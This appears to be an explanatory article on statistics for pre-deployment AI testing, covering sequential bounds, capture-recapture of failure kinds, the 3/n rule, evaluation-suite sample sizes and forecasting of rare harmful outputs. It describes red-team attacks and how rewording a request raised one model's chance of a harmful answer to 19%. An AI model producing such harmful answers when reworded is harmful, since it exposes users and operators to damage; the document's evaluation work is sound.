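If a team keeps recalculating its estimate during testing and stops once the figure looks low enough, it is likely to stop when the figure is too low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks it.

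They explain it as a series of bets. Suppose a gambler doubts that the next conversation has at least a 1% chance of containing a new kind of failure. She starts with €1. In a simple version of the game, each conversation without a new kind multiplies her money by 1.01, and each one with a new kind multiplies it by 0.01. If the chance really is 1%, her money stays the same on average:

0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

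In a fair game like this, she has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20. If she does reach it, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind has fallen below 1%. This takes 302 conversations if no new kinds appear. She loses 99% of her money each time one does, so Li and colleagues' method spreads the money over bets of different sizes that start at different times.

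The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had identified failures in the sessions, and software sorted those failures into 538 kinds. Because the researchers drew sessions at random from this fixed collection, they could calculate the true chance of finding a new kind at every point. The limit stayed above the true chance throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials, slightly better than the guaranteed 95%. It was also tighter than limits based on Good-Turing.

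However, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure. That is weak assurance for so much testing, partly because the failures were sorted so finely. Using a cheap automated grader for most sessions reduced the number needing careful grading to 896 but increased the total to 8,943.

Software testers have used Good-Turing too. Li and colleagues explain that those testers usually try to cover a program's possible inputs evenly, whereas a team deploying an AI system wants to know about the inputs people will actually send.

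### Two teams and their overlap

If two teams search for failures separately, they can estimate the total number of kinds of failure from how many kinds both teams find. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release the animals they catch, then check how many animals in the next catch are already marked. Software engineers have applied the method to faults in code.

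Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure in the shop's agent and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures there are, then:

total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 kinds, so about 42 are missing. The estimated total of 100 is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 150 if the teams had eight kinds in common and 75 if they had 16, and chance alone could easily account for a difference of that size.

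A more serious problem is that some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose the agent has 100 kinds of failure, 40 easy to find and 60 hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 38, with about 26 in common, so the estimate will be 38 × 38 ÷ 26 ≈ 55. Together the teams will have found about 50 kinds, so they will think about five are missing when about 50 are.

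Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. If nobody on either team would think of a recalled heater, the estimated total leaves that failure out. If the teams instead divide the work, so that one tests refunds and the other tests email, they will find few of the same failures and the estimate will be far too high.

The two analyses of a car's collision-avoidance system show how capture-recapture can underestimate the number of missing hazards. The analysts found 30 distinct hazards between them. The one using STPA found 22 and the one using FMEA found the equivalent of 19, with 11 in common. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38, which leaves only eight that neither analyst found. The true number may be much higher, because the analysts worked from the same documents and neither listed any human errors.

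Planted failures can replace one of the two teams. If testers find 15 of 20 planted failures, along with 30 natural kinds, they seem to find about 75% of what is there. That suggests there are 40 natural kinds, ten of them still missing. This method avoids the risk that two teams think alike, but if planted failures are easier to find than natural ones, more than ten are missing.

### When nothing goes wrong

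Many test results consist of no failures at all. If an agent has a chance *p* of failing each test, it will pass *n* independent tests with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The value of *p* that makes this 5% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the shop runs 300 late-refund tests and the agent passes them all, the bound is 1%. An agent that wrongly pays one late request in 100 would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

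If many of the 300 tests are alike, they provide less evidence than 300 independent tests would. Suppose the shop wrote 30 conversations, each in ten different wordings. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent tests and raises the bound to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

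Reports also need to say what they are counting. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of them were harmful. As Kaur points out, readers can estimate how many prompts can lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

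The bound applies only to failures the grader can recognise. If the grader misses half of all late refunds, the shop's bound doubles to 2%. If it checks only the payment, the 300 passes are no evidence about whether the agent gave someone's address to a stranger. OpenAI's prediction about new types of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic covered more kinds of failure, because its audit looked for anything unfamiliar.

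### How far can a clean result change a belief?

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, asks how much one result can change what a reasonable person believes when there is a limit on the number of tests. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the result if the risk is high) ÷ (chance of the result if the risk is acceptable)

Multiplying the odds that the risk is high by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

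Suppose a company says that it has halved a model's rate of harmful answers. Either the rate is still *p* or it is now *p*/2. The chance of *n* clean answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ in the second, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of:

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

The table applies this to a clean result on 520 prompts, for someone who initially considers the two cases equally likely. It also shows how many clean answers would reduce the odds tenfold.

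| Old rate of harm | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the rate is still high | Prompts needed for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

A clean result that is strong evidence about a common harm is very weak evidence about a rare one. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the old rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur therefore argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms instead of building ever larger tests.

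Kaur compared eight well-known evaluation suites with these limits. The harm rates were assumptions, and the only thing that the calculations took from each suite was its number of prompts. The paper names five of the eight:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result if 1% of answers are harmful | The same if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
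| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Almost 0 | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, this would take 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many. Comparing two models is harder. None of the suites has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the largest has a 59.3% chance. These figures reflect the suites' sample sizes, not their quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless questions that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a clean result would mean something different for each.

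The derivation is correct, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but one of the paper's main comparisons is misleading. Kaur writes that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer among them. Both results suggest that the rate has fallen, because a tester would expect about five harmful answers if it were still 1%. Kaur mentions this only later in the paper, so someone reading the comparison alone could take the single harmful answer as bad news.

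Skilled attackers can provide more evidence about an agent than a long list of prompts. Suppose a red team would break a faulty agent 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break an agent, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.11, so a single attempt divides the odds that the agent is faulty by nine. If the team would break a sound agent 85% of the time, the ratio is only 0.67. A hundred messages that build on one another count as one attempt.

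These success rates are illustrative, not measured. APIsec sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that skilled attacks are worth more than standard prompts. The shop can test this itself by having its red team attack copies of the agent with and without planted failures.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

An agent that passes 1,000 tests may still fail at some point in a million conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small samples. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers measured each request's chance of getting a particular bad answer, then looked at how the highest chance increased with the number of requests.

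Suppose the shop measures 1,000 requests and sees this pattern:

| How unusual the request is | Chance that the agent gives the bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Measured |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 (10⁻⁰·⁵) | Forecast |

The exponent halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold, and the forecast extends this pattern. Jones and colleagues applied a transformation that makes such a pattern linear, then fitted the equivalent of a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in each sample.

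The main test used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests would be. It mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they reassure the developer. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

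The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the new requests came from the same source as the old ones. At the shop, that would no longer hold if customers discovered a trick and shared it. The method also requires someone to name the bad answer beforehand, so it can show that a listed failure is more likely than it looked but can't identify new ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) focuses on measuring the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single request. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

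Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity to create a less safe version. They sampled answers from this version and gave each harmful one less weight according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. The estimate for the original model is:

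100 × (1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Sampling the original model 500 times would find nothing about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to produce estimates that generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest cases.

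Harmless-looking changes of wording could also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model rephrased the request. An accurate estimate for one wording of a late-refund request would therefore be little help in predicting failures when the next customer words it differently.

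Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the riskiest of the rest, and the predictions were good. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both parts. Entirely new requests would probably be harder to predict. Their method also requires access to the model's internal workings, and they tested it only on small models answering single messages.

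Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models write far too much, using as few as 200 prompts. Their method needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It reaches a rare event in stages, and at each stage the software generates more prompts like the ones that got that far. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the chance of an extreme answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. However, the software assembles the prompts from random numbers, and the results changed with the model that supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting what users will see.

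Even a correct forecast doesn't show developers what to fix. Skapars and Manino (2026) argue in *BLOOM-WILT* that a realistic example of a failure helps developers more than an estimate of its frequency, because they can study the example to find the cause.

### What a team may claim when surprises stop

When a red team stops finding new kinds of failure, its members may have run out of ideas. The organization can check by bringing in a tester who has not seen the earlier results. If she finds three new kinds on her first day, the team's lack of new findings was weak evidence that the agent had few left to find.

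Randomly chosen conversations support a stronger claim. Suppose the shop decides in advance to grade 3,000 of them and finds no new kinds of failure. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the chance that a conversation contains one, which still allows about six such failures in a month of 6,000 conversations. The shop can't use this rule if it kept grading until it had 3,000 conversations in a row with no new kind of failure, because it could have restarted the count each time it found one. It would then need a bound like Li and colleagues', which allows for repeated checking.

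The graders may also have missed something. If they found 18 of 20 planted failures, the 3,000 conversations are worth about 2,700, and the bound becomes one in 900. The shop could then write:

"In March, we graded 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with version 14 of the agent for any harm to the shop or a customer. We found no new kinds of failure beyond those on our list of 28 February. We found 18 of 20 planted failures. If next month's conversations are similar, and we notice real failures as often as planted ones, we are 95% confident that fewer than about one in 900 will contain a new kind of failure."

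The shop could not honestly shorten this to "we have found all the ways our agent can fail". It also couldn't apply the figure to version 15, to the December rush, or to people who try to trick the agent. The figure also counts a €5 mistake and a house fire equally. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. So the shop should keep sending every message about sparks or smoke to staff, however long it goes without a surprise.
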